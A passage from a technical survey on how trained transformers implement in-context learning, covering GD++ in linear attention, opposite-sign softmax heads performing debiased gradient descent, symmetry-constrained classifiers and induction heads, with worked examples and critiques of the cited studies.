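The directions stay the same, but large variances shrink more than small ones. This helps because a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so a step size that is safe for the largest eigenvalue makes slow progress along the smallest. Progress is slower when the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is larger.

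Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1. With $\gamma=1/3$, one layer turns them into 0.444 and 0.093, and the condition number falls from 10 to 4.8. In the table, each layer uses the best step size for its current eigenvalues and sets $\gamma$ to $1/(3\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest of them. Plain gradient descent uses the best constant step size.

| Layer | Condition number on entry (GD++) | Error left, GD++ | Error left, plain gradient descent |
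|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 53% | 67% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 22% | 55% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.2% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.18% | 37% |
| 6 | 1.005 | 0.0005% | 30% |

The first row is the same for both methods because a layer computes its label update from the features it receives, so changing the features helps only from the next layer on. In the last layer, the output of the feature-to-feature block therefore goes unused, much like that of the block that faded in the last of the unshared TD layers.

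Even with the best choice of a separate step size for each layer, a six-layer plain network leaves up to 3.9% of the error when eigenvalues can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1. The GD++ figures in the table hold for that whole range. GD++ does better because $K$ plain steps can only produce a polynomial of degree $K$ in $\lambda$, while $K$ GD++ steps produce one of degree $(3^K-1)/2$, or 364 for six layers.

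*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that GD++ needs on the order of $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers to reach error $\varepsilon$ at condition number $\kappa$. Plain gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. The faster rate is typical of second-order methods such as Newton's, which correct for the curvature of the loss.

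### How closely trained networks matched GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced the behaviour of a network that applies the same layer twice using only the step size and one other parameter, $\gamma$. Early in training, the network's predictions resembled those of plain gradient descent, but they later diverged. The trained network matched GD++ almost perfectly, including on inputs larger than those in training, and averaging its rescaled weights with the GD++ construction did not worsen its performance. In a plot of a three-layer network with shared weights, the feature-to-feature block of $P$ is diagonal with equal entries. The label entry has a different value and acts as the step size.

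Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained $\gamma$ with the data. For prompts with 25 examples, they report a $\gamma$ of 0.099 (without the factor $1/n$) and eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7. By the formula above, this $\gamma$ lowers the largest possible condition number from about 80 to about 16. A slightly larger $\gamma$ would lower it further. They attribute the difference between the two values of $\gamma$ to the simplicity of this calculation, which uses only the extreme eigenvalues across all tasks.

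Matching a network with five separate layers required a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, and the agreement with GD++ was again almost perfect. But averaging the weights raised the loss for most random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that the cause is scale factors that influence each other across layers. Residual additions rule out exact rescaling between layers, so a more likely explanation is that different settings of the ten numbers work about equally well. In plain gradient descent, for example, a step of 0.5 followed by one of 1.5 gives the same predictions as the two steps in the opposite order. Averaging those two networks gives two steps of 1, which is a different algorithm. In a deep network, a failed averaging test is therefore weak evidence against a match.

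The trained network and the comparison algorithm also agreed for a ten-layer network with shared weights and, less closely, for a twelve-layer network with four heads per layer and feed-forward layers. They agreed less well for deep networks without shared weights when tested far outside the training range. In networks of more than two layers, the researchers clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 in both the trained network and the algorithm, which limits how much the two can differ.

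### What the loss landscape explains

Ahn and colleagues study deep networks under two assumptions about the blocks. In the more restrictive version, the label-to-label entry of $P$ is 1, the rest of $P$ is zero, and training can change only the feature-to-feature block of each $Q$, which they call $A_i$. Every such network performs gradient descent with $A_i$ as the preconditioner of step $i$. The other version also lets training change the feature-to-feature block of each $P$, called $B_i$. In both versions, all remaining blocks stay at zero.

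Their strongest multi-layer result concerns two layers without the $B_i$. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the $A_i$ are symmetric, some global minimum has diagonal $A_i$, so each feature has its own step size in each layer. For any number of layers, they consider features with covariance $\Sigma$ and hidden rules with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, and prove that the loss gradient becomes arbitrarily small among weights of the form

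$$A_i=a_i\Sigma^{-1},\qquad B_i=b_iI,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers. For $\Sigma=I$ this is GD++. The same holds for $A_i=a_i\Sigma^{-1}$ when the $B_i$ are fixed at zero. Ahn and colleagues also prove that the loss can have several critical points, meaning weights at which the gradient is zero. The theorem therefore shows that GD++ is a place where training could stop, and leaves open whether training gets there.

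Their experiments give evidence that it does. They trained three layers on five features, with variances from 1/16 to 1 along randomly chosen directions. With the $B_i$ fixed at zero, the trained $A_i$ were close to multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The factors had the same sign and magnitudes of about 0.69, 0.42 and 1.71. In rescaled features, each step removes all error at one eigenvalue, about 1.4, 2.4 and 0.6 respectively, so the three layers cover different parts of the eigenvalue range. When the $B_i$ were trained too, the first two settled near 0.90 and 0.56 times the identity, with no off-diagonal entry larger than 0.02. The loss doesn't depend on the third $B_i$.

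The experiment with the $B_i$ fixed at zero is also a warning. Its loss fell almost to zero and its weights matched the theory closely. Anyone who had fixed the block to simplify the mathematics would have found convincing evidence for preconditioned gradient descent, with no sign that training would use the block if it could. (The two experiments used prompts of 20 and 10 examples, so their losses don't show how much the block helps.)

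### The same blocks in matrix completion

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained linear attention to fill in the missing corner of a matrix:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}A&C\\B&D\end{pmatrix},\qquad D\ \text{hidden}.$$

The full matrix has the same rank as $A$, so the visible blocks $A$, $B$ and $C$ determine the hidden block, $D=BA^{+}C$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. Each row of the full matrix is a token. A row of $A$ contains features, the entries of $C$ beside it are its labels, and the rows of $B$ are queries, so the task is linear regression with several labels and queries. In the main experiments, $A$ was 18 by 18, $D$ was 2 by 2 and the rank was 10. Half of the matrices contained noise.

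To read off the algorithm, Lutz and colleagues simplified the weights step by step and checked that the error stayed low:

- They reduced eight heads per layer to one, with little effect on the error.
- They multiplied out the factors. In each layer, $Q$ was close to a multiple of the identity in the feature-to-feature block and zero elsewhere. $P$ had one multiple of the identity for the features and another for the labels.
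- They set every entry smaller than 1.5 times the matrix's average absolute entry to zero and replaced the rest with shared values. For this $Q$, the cutoff is about 7% of a diagonal entry.
- They looked for a pattern in the three remaining numbers per layer. Their products scale as $\rho=1/\|A\|^2$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest singular value of the current $A$.

With $\gamma$ for the feature update and $\eta$ for the label update, the resulting rule is

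$$A\leftarrow A-\gamma\rho AA^\top A,\quad B\leftarrow B-\gamma\rho BA^\top A,\quad C\leftarrow C-\eta\rho AA^\top C,\quad D\leftarrow D-\eta\rho BA^\top C,$$

with $\gamma\approx1$ and $\eta\approx1.9$. (With these signs the answer is $-D$. The paper's convergence proof uses a plus in the last update.) Finally, they ran the rule by itself and compared the whole prompt matrix after every layer with the network's. The mean squared difference per entry never exceeded about 0.0005. This is a stricter test than comparing predictions alone.

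They trained separate networks in three computational settings. Training in the unconstrained setting produced the weights just described. In the distributed setting, several machines each hold some of the visible columns, and each machine has one head that can attend only to that machine's data. The value-output matrices could have passed any information between machines, but after training they passed only the updates to $C$ and $D$. Each machine updated its own $A$ and $B$ by the same rule as before.

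In the computation-limited setting, queries and keys had only 5 dimensions, so the feature-to-feature block of $Q$ could not be a multiple of an 18-by-18 identity. In a single network, the feature-to-feature blocks of $P$ and $Q$ look like noise. Lutz and colleagues found that both have rank 5, are similar up to sign and scale (relative difference 0.28), and have eigenvalues and entries distributed like those of a random projection. The network thus applies the same rule to a random five-dimensional summary of the features. Averaging the blocks over ten training runs reveals this pattern, because the result is close to the identity, although averaging could hide stray entries in the TD plots.

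For the unconstrained rule, they prove the same rate as Vladymyrov and colleagues, $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, using $\gamma=1/3$ and $\eta=1$. The proof has two phases, both visible in the table above. The condition number first falls by at least a constant factor per layer. Once it is below about 2, each layer roughly squares its excess over 1, as in the steps from 0.46 to 0.09 to 0.005.

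This theorem assumes that $\rho$ is recomputed for every prompt. A trained network can't do this because its weights contain one fixed value per layer. That value reflects the largest matrices in a typical training batch. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training loss and attribute them to matrices with an unusually large $\|A\|$.

For the distributed rule, the number of rounds grows as $\log\kappa_{\max}+\alpha^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the largest condition number on any machine and $\alpha$ is small if some direction is missing from most machines' data. The paper says that orthogonal data give $\alpha=1$, but by its own definition $\alpha$ is at most $1/M$ for $M$ machines with orthogonal data. A heuristic argument in the paper suggests that using 5-dimensional summaries of 18 features slows the rule by a factor of about 18/5.

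Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is the same as GD++ but object to the name, because nothing in training refers to a parameter that gradient descent could be optimising and because the update of $A$ resembles the Newton–Schulz method for inverting matrices. The two updates match exactly when $\gamma=1/3$ and $A$ is rescaled after each layer. However, in an appendix they also rewrite the rule as gradient steps on a matrix of regression coefficients, using the transformed data, and Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of every linear transformer maintains such a linear model. The same weights therefore fit both descriptions, gradient descent and Newton–Schulz. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives another example, in which a construction for the exact regression formula produces approximately the same output as two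 gradient steps.

### Telling apart algorithms that share a block pattern

A reader who expects plain gradient descent could easily miss the active block by looking only at the average size of the entries expected to be zero. With ten features, $P$ has 120 such entries. If the ten feature entries on its diagonal were as large as the label entry and the rest were zero, the average absolute value of the 120 would still be only 0.08 times the size of the label entry.

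The same pattern of zeros can implement different algorithms, depending on the nonzero values. Reversing the sign of $\gamma$ in the two-eigenvalue example leaves every zero in place, but one layer then raises the condition number from 10 to 17. Rescaling can't change this sign, or the ratio of the feature entry to the label entry within $P$. That ratio is zero for plain gradient descent, about 0.90 and 0.56 in the first two layers of Ahn and colleagues, about 0.52 in the networks of Lutz and colleagues, and 0.33 in their theorem.

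The most direct test is to check whether the features change between layers. Plain gradient descent never changes them, while GD++ shrinks them along directions of high variance.

Setting the block to zero also shows that it is active, but the resulting increase in error overstates its contribution. In the two-eigenvalue example, the second layer's step size of 3.7 suits the shrunken features. Without the shrinking, that step is far too long, and after two layers the error along the direction with the larger eigenvalue is 2.2 times its starting value. Plain gradient descent with its own step size would have reduced it to 0.67 times the starting value. A fair comparison requires retuning the step sizes after removing the block, as von Oswald and colleagues in effect did by fitting plain gradient descent separately.

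Prompts with a high condition number can distinguish fast methods from slow ones even when the weights are too complicated to read. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a twelve-layer softmax transformer and fitted a new output layer after each of its layers to see how the predictions improved. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer corresponded to about three iterations of a Newton method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer's predictions grew exponentially with depth.

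Fu and colleagues then gave half of the input directions 100 times the variance of the others and chose new directions for every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could help. The network still performed like 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. These results rule out gradient descent, either plain or with a fixed preconditioner, but they don't single out Newton's method. BFGS, another fast method, also matched the layers, and GD++ converges at a second-order rate too. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method.

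Varying the noise in the labels distinguishes GD++ from its extensions. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that if all blocks are multiples of the identity, four numbers describe a layer, and GD++ uses only two of them. The other two require a nonzero label-to-label entry in $Q$. This entry lets a layer shrink its predictions or its steps in response to the size of the labels, which grows with the noise.

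They trained networks on prompts with different noise levels and measured the error at each level. GD++ did about as well as ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) with the penalty tuned to a single noise level. With three or more layers, networks that could use the additional entry adapted to the noise in each prompt. That entry, which GD++ sets to zero, was useful here, just as the feature-to-feature block was useful in the comparison with plain gradient descent.

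Networks that write out intermediate estimates can also learn a different algorithm from the one expected. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, the trained weights matched plain gradient descent. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) uses the same task. With two-stage training, a single linear attention layer instead learns the heavy-ball method, which adds a multiple of the previous step to each new one.

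## Softmax attention: regression with many heads and classification with enforced symmetry

The regression and value-prediction networks whose weights matched a construction all used linear attention. For softmax networks trained on value prediction, the only evidence was a match in behaviour. Softmax makes a gradient step harder to build, because a head can only return a weighted average of the labels times a constant. Regression networks with several heads contain pairs of heads with opposite signs, which together compute the step. In deeper softmax networks trained on classification, the weights look disordered, and the known algorithm comes from a second network trained under an extra constraint.

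### What one softmax head computes

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one layer of softmax attention with one to four heads. Each prompt had 40 examples, each with five independent features of variance 1. The rule's coefficients had variance 1/5, so the labels were typically about 1 in size, and the label noise had variance 0.1. They started from PyTorch's default random weights and trained all four factors of each head for 500,000 steps of Adam.

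The same half of the entries affects the prediction as with linear attention, 36 of the 72 in each head's $Q$ and $P$. In this half, every head ended with the same pattern (asterisks mark unread entries):

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}\omega I&*\\0&*\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}*&*\\0&\mu\end{pmatrix}.$$

These are the blocks of the gradient descent construction, and two numbers now describe a head. Its contribution to the answer is

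$$\mu\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,y_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(\omega\,x_i^\top x_q)}{\sum_k\exp(\omega\,x_k^\top x_q)}.$$

Statisticians call this kernel regression. Examples that resemble the query count for more, and $\omega$ sets how much more.

A query whose features are all zero shows the problem with using a single head. The right answer is 0, but all the attention scores are equal, so the head returns $\mu$ times the average label $\bar y$. With 40 examples, $\bar y$ is typically about 0.17 away from zero.

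For small $\omega$, a first-order expansion shows the same thing for every query. Replacing $\exp(s)$ by $1+s$ gives

$$a_i\approx\frac1n\big(1+\omega\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_q\big),\qquad \sum_i a_iy_i\approx\bar y+\frac{\omega}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_q,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the examples' features. The last term is a gradient step, apart from the subtraction of $\bar x$. Its step size in the answer is $\mu\omega$, which should be a little below 1. A small $\omega$ therefore requires a large $\mu$, which also magnifies $\bar y$. With a larger $\omega$, the expansion no longer holds and the head stops being close to linear in the query. The trained single head ended between these extremes, with $\omega\approx0.52$ and $\mu\approx1.42$.

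### Two heads of opposite sign

The two-head network ended with $\omega\approx0.13$ and $\mu\approx3.5$ in one head, and the negatives of both numbers in the other. When we add the two expansions, the average label cancels and the gradient terms add up:

$$\hat y\approx\frac{2\mu\omega}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_q.$$

The prompt from the first section shows the cancellation. Its labels are 2, −1 and 1, and its scores are 2, 1 and 3.

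| Head | Attention weights | Weighted average of the labels | Times $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega=0.1$, $\mu=5$ | 0.332, 0.301, 0.367 | 0.731 | 3.66 |
| $\omega=-0.1$, $\mu=-5$ | 0.332, 0.367, 0.301 | 0.598 | −2.99 |
| Sum | | | 0.67 |

With linear attention, reversing both signs leaves a head's function unchanged, so the second head would be a copy of the first. With softmax, the two heads compute different functions, and the difference between them cancels the average label. This cancellation doesn't depend entirely on the expansion, because reversing the query swaps the two heads' attention weights and so exactly reverses the sign of the prediction, as a linear rule requires.

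He et al. call the resulting algorithm debiased gradient descent. For this prompt, the formula gives 2/3 at step size 1. Plain gradient descent gives 2, and the right answer is 3. Subtracting $\bar x$ increases the error here because three examples are too few for the features to average out. With 40 examples, the subtraction makes little difference. For the data in the experiment, the best debiased step leaves 14.3% of the squared error and the best plain step leaves 14.0%, which explains why the measured error curves of both algorithms and the trained network coincide.

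The trained step size $2\mu\omega$ was 0.887. The theory of He and colleagues predicts $1/(1+(1+\sigma^2)d/n)=0.879$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. They derive this formula from an approximate loss, but directly calculating the average error of the debiased step gives the same formula.

### Which numbers the loss determines

Their approximate loss also explains the arrangement of the heads. Written as a series, it is

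$$\sigma^2+\Big(1-\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2+\frac{1+\sigma^2}{n}\Big[\Big(\sum_h\mu_h\Big)^2+d\Big(\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2+\frac{d^2}{2}\Big(\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h^2\Big)^2+\cdots\Big],$$

with sums over the heads $h$. The first squared term favours a step size near 1. In the bracket, $\sum\mu_h$ multiplies the average label, so training pushes it towards zero. If all $\omega_h$ also have the same magnitude, every term with an even power of $\omega_h$ vanishes too. A single head can't cancel any of these terms without also giving up the gradient step. By this formula, the best single head has an error of 0.27 on top of the noise, and the best pair 0.12.

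We learn much less from the formula about $\omega$ and $\mu$ individually. Doubling the trained $\omega$ and readjusting $\mu$ raises the error only from 0.121 to 0.123. Softmax rules out exact rescaling, but approximate rescaling is still possible when the scores are small. The sizes of $Q$ and $P$ are then almost as uninformative as in linear attention.

Replacing the exponential with other functions gives results that support this. He and colleagues trained two-head networks with $1+Cx$ for three values of $C$. Since $C$ only multiplies $\omega$, all three networks could have learned the same function. Their final values of $C\omega$ were 0.184, 0.193 and 0.198, and the step size was 0.88 each time. Networks with $1+\tanh(x)$ and $(1+Cx)^2$ developed the same pattern of opposite heads, with step sizes of about 1.0 by the first-order formula.

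The loss formula assumes the two-number form of each head, so it can't explain why the other blocks are near zero. The evidence for the near-zero blocks comes from the experiment, in which all entries were trainable and the pattern appeared early from random starts. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, had already proved that several softmax heads beat one on this task. According to He and colleagues, the earlier team also observed diagonal query-key blocks of both signs.

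### More heads, correlated features and two labels

Networks with three and four heads learned the same predictor as the two-head network. In one four-head network, one head was positive, two were negative with the same $\omega$, and the fourth had both $\omega$ and $\mu$ near zero. The two negative heads fall under the exception in Nguyen and Montúfar's theorem, so only the sum of their $\mu$ values matters.

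Removing such heads to test them can be misleading. Without its negative head, the two-head network outputs about half its former prediction plus 3.5 times the average label, which is typically an error of 0.58. The large increase in error shows that the head is active, but most of the increase comes from losing the cancellation between the two heads.

In another experiment, neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5, which halved with each further step. The feature-to-feature blocks were no longer diagonal, though still opposite in the two heads. They resembled the preconditioner from Ahn and colleagues' theorem with an added noise term, but He and colleagues only conjecture that the match is exact. The inverse covariance matrix is exactly zero two or more places from the diagonal, whereas the trained blocks and this preconditioner both have small entries two places away. Rounding those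 entries to zero would have suggested a slightly different algorithm.

They also trained networks to predict two labels at once from six features. The first label depended on features 1 to 4 and the second on features 3 to 6. With four heads, each label got its own pair of opposite heads, which used only the relevant features. With three heads, the pattern varied between runs. In one run, a single head was positive for the second label and negative for the first, and all three heads contributed to both. The network still computed nearly the same two gradient steps, but this is visible only after summing the products of $\mu$ and $\omega$ over all heads.

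Finally, they took networks trained on prompts of 40 examples and tested them on prompts of 10 to 100. The softmax networks' error kept falling as prompts grew longer, while linear attention's error rose beyond 40 examples. The linear layer divided by 40 whatever the prompt's length, so its step was 2.5 times too long at 100 examples. Dividing by the actual number of examples would remove this disadvantage. Softmax does this automatically, but its step size is also fixed in the weights, and on very long prompts the two-head network would still predict only about 89% of the correct value.

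### Classification networks with unreadable weights

Constructions based on gradient descent also exist for classification. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proves that linear attention can take one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, and that softmax attention can implement a kernel version with an adaptive step size. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that $L$ softmax layers can take exactly $L$ steps of normalized gradient descent, which rescales each step. In both papers' algorithms, the examples' features stay fixed while the classifier improves.

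*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) examines what trained networks do. Each prompt contains 64 examples with seven normally distributed features. Each of three classes has a random direction, and a point belongs to the class whose direction has the largest inner product with it. The label has three entries, with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The networks have one, two or five layers, each with one softmax head, and they classify about as well as logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

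The merged 10-by-10 matrices show little visible structure. Lutz and colleagues attribute this to arbitrary internal coordinates that can differ from layer to layer, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Merging the factors already removes changes of basis within a head, and residual additions tightly limit changes of basis between layers, because every layer adds to slots whose meaning the prompt fixes. The layers probably treat features and classes unequally, in ways that have little effect on the final output.

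### Why the permutation has to be random

The task itself doesn't distinguish between features or between classes. Renumbering the features leaves the right answer unchanged, and renaming the classes renames the answer. To impose this symmetry on every layer, Lutz and colleagues shuffle the seven feature slots and the three label slots before the attention step, then undo the shuffle on the result before adding it to the prompt matrix. If $\Pi$ is the matrix of the shuffle, the layer behaves as if its weights were

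$$\Pi^\top Q\,\Pi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pi^\top P\,\Pi.$$

Shuffling with a fixed $\Pi$ doesn't change which functions the layer can compute, because training can find $\Pi Q\Pi^\top$ instead of $Q$, and the shuffle turns it back into $Q$.

By contrast, drawing a new random $\Pi$ for every prompt, layer and training step discourages unequal weighting of the features. Suppose $Q$ gives the first feature twice the weight of the others. The double weight now falls on a different feature each time, and later layers can't compensate because they have no information about which one it was. The inequality only adds noise to the predictions, so training tends to remove it. Removal isn't guaranteed, but shuffling left the trained matrices almost unchanged, and Lutz and colleagues could leave the shuffles out at test time.

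There are 30,240 possible shuffles, and a 10-by-10 matrix that none of them changes has only six free numbers. The feature-to-feature block has one number for its diagonal and one for everything else, and so does the label-to-label block. Each mixed block has a single repeated number. Most of the tidiness in the plots therefore comes from the constraint. What training contributed is that three of the six numbers ended near zero, which leaves

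$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha I&0\\0&\gamma\,(I+\delta J)\end{pmatrix},$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones. The three zeros make sense, because the task also stays the same when one feature changes sign everywhere, and a nonzero value in any of the three places would break that symmetry.

The remaining number $\delta$ was close to −1/3 in the trained networks, which centres the labels by subtracting their average over the three classes. With weights of this form, $\delta$ doesn't affect the predictions, although the centring looks like part of the algorithm. Every example's label slots have the same sum, so in the query-key matrix $\delta$ adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. In the value-output matrix, it adds the same amount to every class, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The value −1/3 probably results from starting near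 zero, much like the ratio between $C_2$ and $C_3$ in the image-patch example.

### An update that moves features and labels together

With $\delta=-1/3$, each matrix has two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ in $Q$ and $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$ in $P$. Write $\tilde y$ for a label vector after centring. Each layer then updates every token $j$, including the query, by

$$x_j\leftarrow x_j+\alpha'\sum_{i=1}^n a_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad y_j\leftarrow y_j+\gamma'\sum_{i=1}^n a_{ij}\,\tilde y_i,$$

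where the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are proportional to $\exp(\alpha\,x_i^\top x_j+\gamma\,\tilde y_i^\top\tilde y_j)$ and add up to one over the examples. Both lines use the same attention weights, which depend on features and labels together. All four numbers can differ from layer to layer.

A case with one feature and two classes shows the interaction. Suppose the class A example has feature 1, the class B example has feature −1, and the query has feature 0.5. Take $\alpha=1$, $\gamma=5$, $\alpha'=0.08$ and $\gamma'=0.1$, the values Lutz and colleagues use in a simulation. In the first layer, the query has no label, so only the features count, and A gets 73% of the query's attention. The layer moves the query's feature to 0.54 and writes a small vote for A into the query's label slots. In the second layer, the features alone would give A 76%, because the query and the examples have moved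 further from zero. The vote raises this to 80%.

Lutz and colleagues compare the update to mean shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves each point towards the average of its neighbours. They prove that, for suitable constant coefficients, the query's preference for the correct class grows exponentially with depth, provided that all examples of that class are more similar to one another than to any example of another class. With 64 normally distributed points in seven dimensions, this condition is practically never met. The theorem shows that some versions of the update classify well on well-separated data, but it does not cover the trained networks.

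### How closely the simplified weights match

Lutz and colleagues gave the two kinds of network the same prompts and compared the probability given to the correct class, the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the query's features, and the sensitivity of those scores to each example. The rank correlation between networks was above 0.95 for the derivatives and about 0.8 for the sensitivities, as high as between two unconstrained networks from different runs. When the two networks were given different prompts, the correlation was near zero.

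They also simplified the constrained network's weights and compared its predicted probabilities with those of the unconstrained network. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one network's probabilities that the other accounts for.

| Compared with the unconstrained network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Constrained network, both averaged over five runs | above 0.98 |
| Three numbers per matrix ($\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\delta$) | about 0.96 |
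| Two numbers per matrix ($\delta$ fixed at −1/3) | about 0.9 |

Averaging over runs makes the first $R^2$ higher than it would be between single networks. If all the differences between runs were independent, an $R^2$ of 0.98 between averages of five would correspond to only about 0.9 between single runs. The drop from 0.96 to 0.9 is puzzling, since fixing $\delta$ alone shouldn't change any prediction. It may come from how the other numbers were fitted.

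The block pattern also appeared when they retrained the networks on related tasks:

- With 30% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones, the weights had the same structure as before.
- When each point belonged to the nearest of several random centres, the constrained and unconstrained networks agreed with an $R^2$ above 0.95.
- In a third task, only eight examples had labels. Adding up to 120 unlabelled ones raised accuracy from about 75% to more than 80%, and the gain disappeared when random noise replaced the unlabelled points. $R^2$ was 0.92.

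The third result fits the update well, because unlabelled points can still shift the features of other tokens. The recurring pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, since the random shuffles impose most of it in every task. When Lutz and colleagues ran the update alone on two intertwined spirals, they found no coefficients that reliably separated the spirals.

### What the match says about the unconstrained network

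In the regression experiment, the pattern appears in the weights of the network the researchers set out to explain. In the classification experiment, the readable weights belong to a different network, which is linked to the original by its behaviour. This match supports a claim about the original network's function, which is that a rule with four numbers per layer predicts most of its output on prompts like those in training.

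It is much weaker evidence about the steps in between, because all three measures depend only on the final output. Swapping the two gradient steps in the earlier averaging example changes the intermediate state but none of the three measures. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found much more ambiguity in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, where several different algorithms could fit the same network even when the tests included its internal states.

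Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show how much a behavioural match can hide. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They compiled these into transformers and made 100 variants of each, all with more than 96% accuracy. Accuracy couldn't tell the algorithms apart, but the hidden states could. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. (Accuracy is a looser test than the three measures that Lutz and colleagues used, so the comparison somewhat overstates the problem.)

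Simplified weights can also mislead. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified transformers by clustering and dimension reduction. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar data, but less closely on data that required systematic generalisation. Sometimes they generalised better than the originals, so a reader relying on them would have thought the originals more principled than they were.

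Two tests would help show how the unconstrained classifier works. The first is to replace each of its matrices with the average over all 30,240 shuffles and measure how much the error rises. If it hardly rises, the irregular part of the weights has little effect. The second is to compare its full prompt matrix after every layer with the two-line update, as the earlier study of matrix completion did for linear attention. Both networks write to the same feature and label slots, so their coordinates don't need to be aligned first. If the features don't move as the update predicts, the network classifies in some other way, even if the outputs agree.

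## Induction heads: a few directions in weight space carry the behaviour

Language models lack the separate feature and label slots of the regression and classification networks. A token's vector starts as the sum of a word embedding and often a position embedding, and each layer adds its output to that vector, so no block of weights handles only words or only positions. Researchers can still read the algorithm from the weights in one well-studied case, the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text.

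### Completing a repeated pair

Given the sequence A B C A, an induction head predicts B, because B followed the first A. This takes two attention layers. In the first, every token attends to its predecessor and copies it, so the vector for B now contains a copy of A. In the second, the last A attends to the token that contains a copy of A, which is B, and B becomes the prediction. Without the first layer, the vector for B would have no trace of the A before it, so the second layer could not match it to the last A.

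In the table, $e_a$ is the embedding of token $a$, $p_t$ is the embedding of position $t$, and $o_b$ is the output embedding the model uses to score $b$ as the next token. The subscripts on $Q$ and $P$ are layer numbers.

| Matrix | Must be large | Plays no part |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_1$ | $p_{t-1}^\top Q_1\,p_t$, so that each position attends to the one before it | All products with token embeddings |
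| $P_1$ | $P_1e_a$, the copy of the token | $P_1p_t$, the copy of its position |
| $Q_2$ | $(P_1e_a)^\top Q_2\,e_a$, so that a token attends to copies of itself | $e_a^\top Q_2\,e_b$ and all products with positions |
| $P_2$ | $o_b^\top P_2\,e_b$, so that the attended token becomes the prediction | $o_b^\top P_2P_1e_a$, which would base the prediction on the attended token's predecessor |

The product $P_1^\top Q_2$ should act on token embeddings like a multiple of the identity. Neither matrix has a correct form by itself, because the first layer can write its copies in almost any direction, as long as the second layer reads from the same one. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tracked this product (transposed) in a two-layer network that learned to copy repeated segments. The product's diagonal began to stand out just as the network started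 to succeed on longer segments and unfamiliar token frequencies. The test works without knowing the embeddings, because a multiple of the identity has the same matrix in every rotated basis.

In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes how his team tested the attention patterns. They replaced each head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the first head's contribution. Exact matching preserved only about 65% of the second's, and also matching on the preceding two tokens added 10 points. The textbook description, exact matching, therefore misses about 35% of the second head's contribution, even in a two-layer model.

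### Matrices as sums of outer products

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, introduced the reading of these matrices as associative memories. (The underlying idea of storing pairs of vectors in a matrix dates from the 1970s.) The outer product $vu^\top$ is a matrix that turns $u$ into $v$ if $u$ has length 1, and turns anything perpendicular to $u$ into zero. A sum of outer products stores many such pairs:

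$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_ju_i^\top,\qquad v_j^\top W u_i\approx\alpha_{ij}.$$

The second formula is exact if the $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors and so are the $v_j$. With this formula, we can measure how strongly a matrix links $u_i$ to $v_j$ by multiplying the matrix by both vectors.

Two dimensions are enough to show why the entries themselves are uninformative. With $u=(0.6,0.8)$ and $v=(0.8,0.6)$, the matrix for this single pair is

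$$vu^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.64\\0.36&0.48\end{pmatrix}.$$

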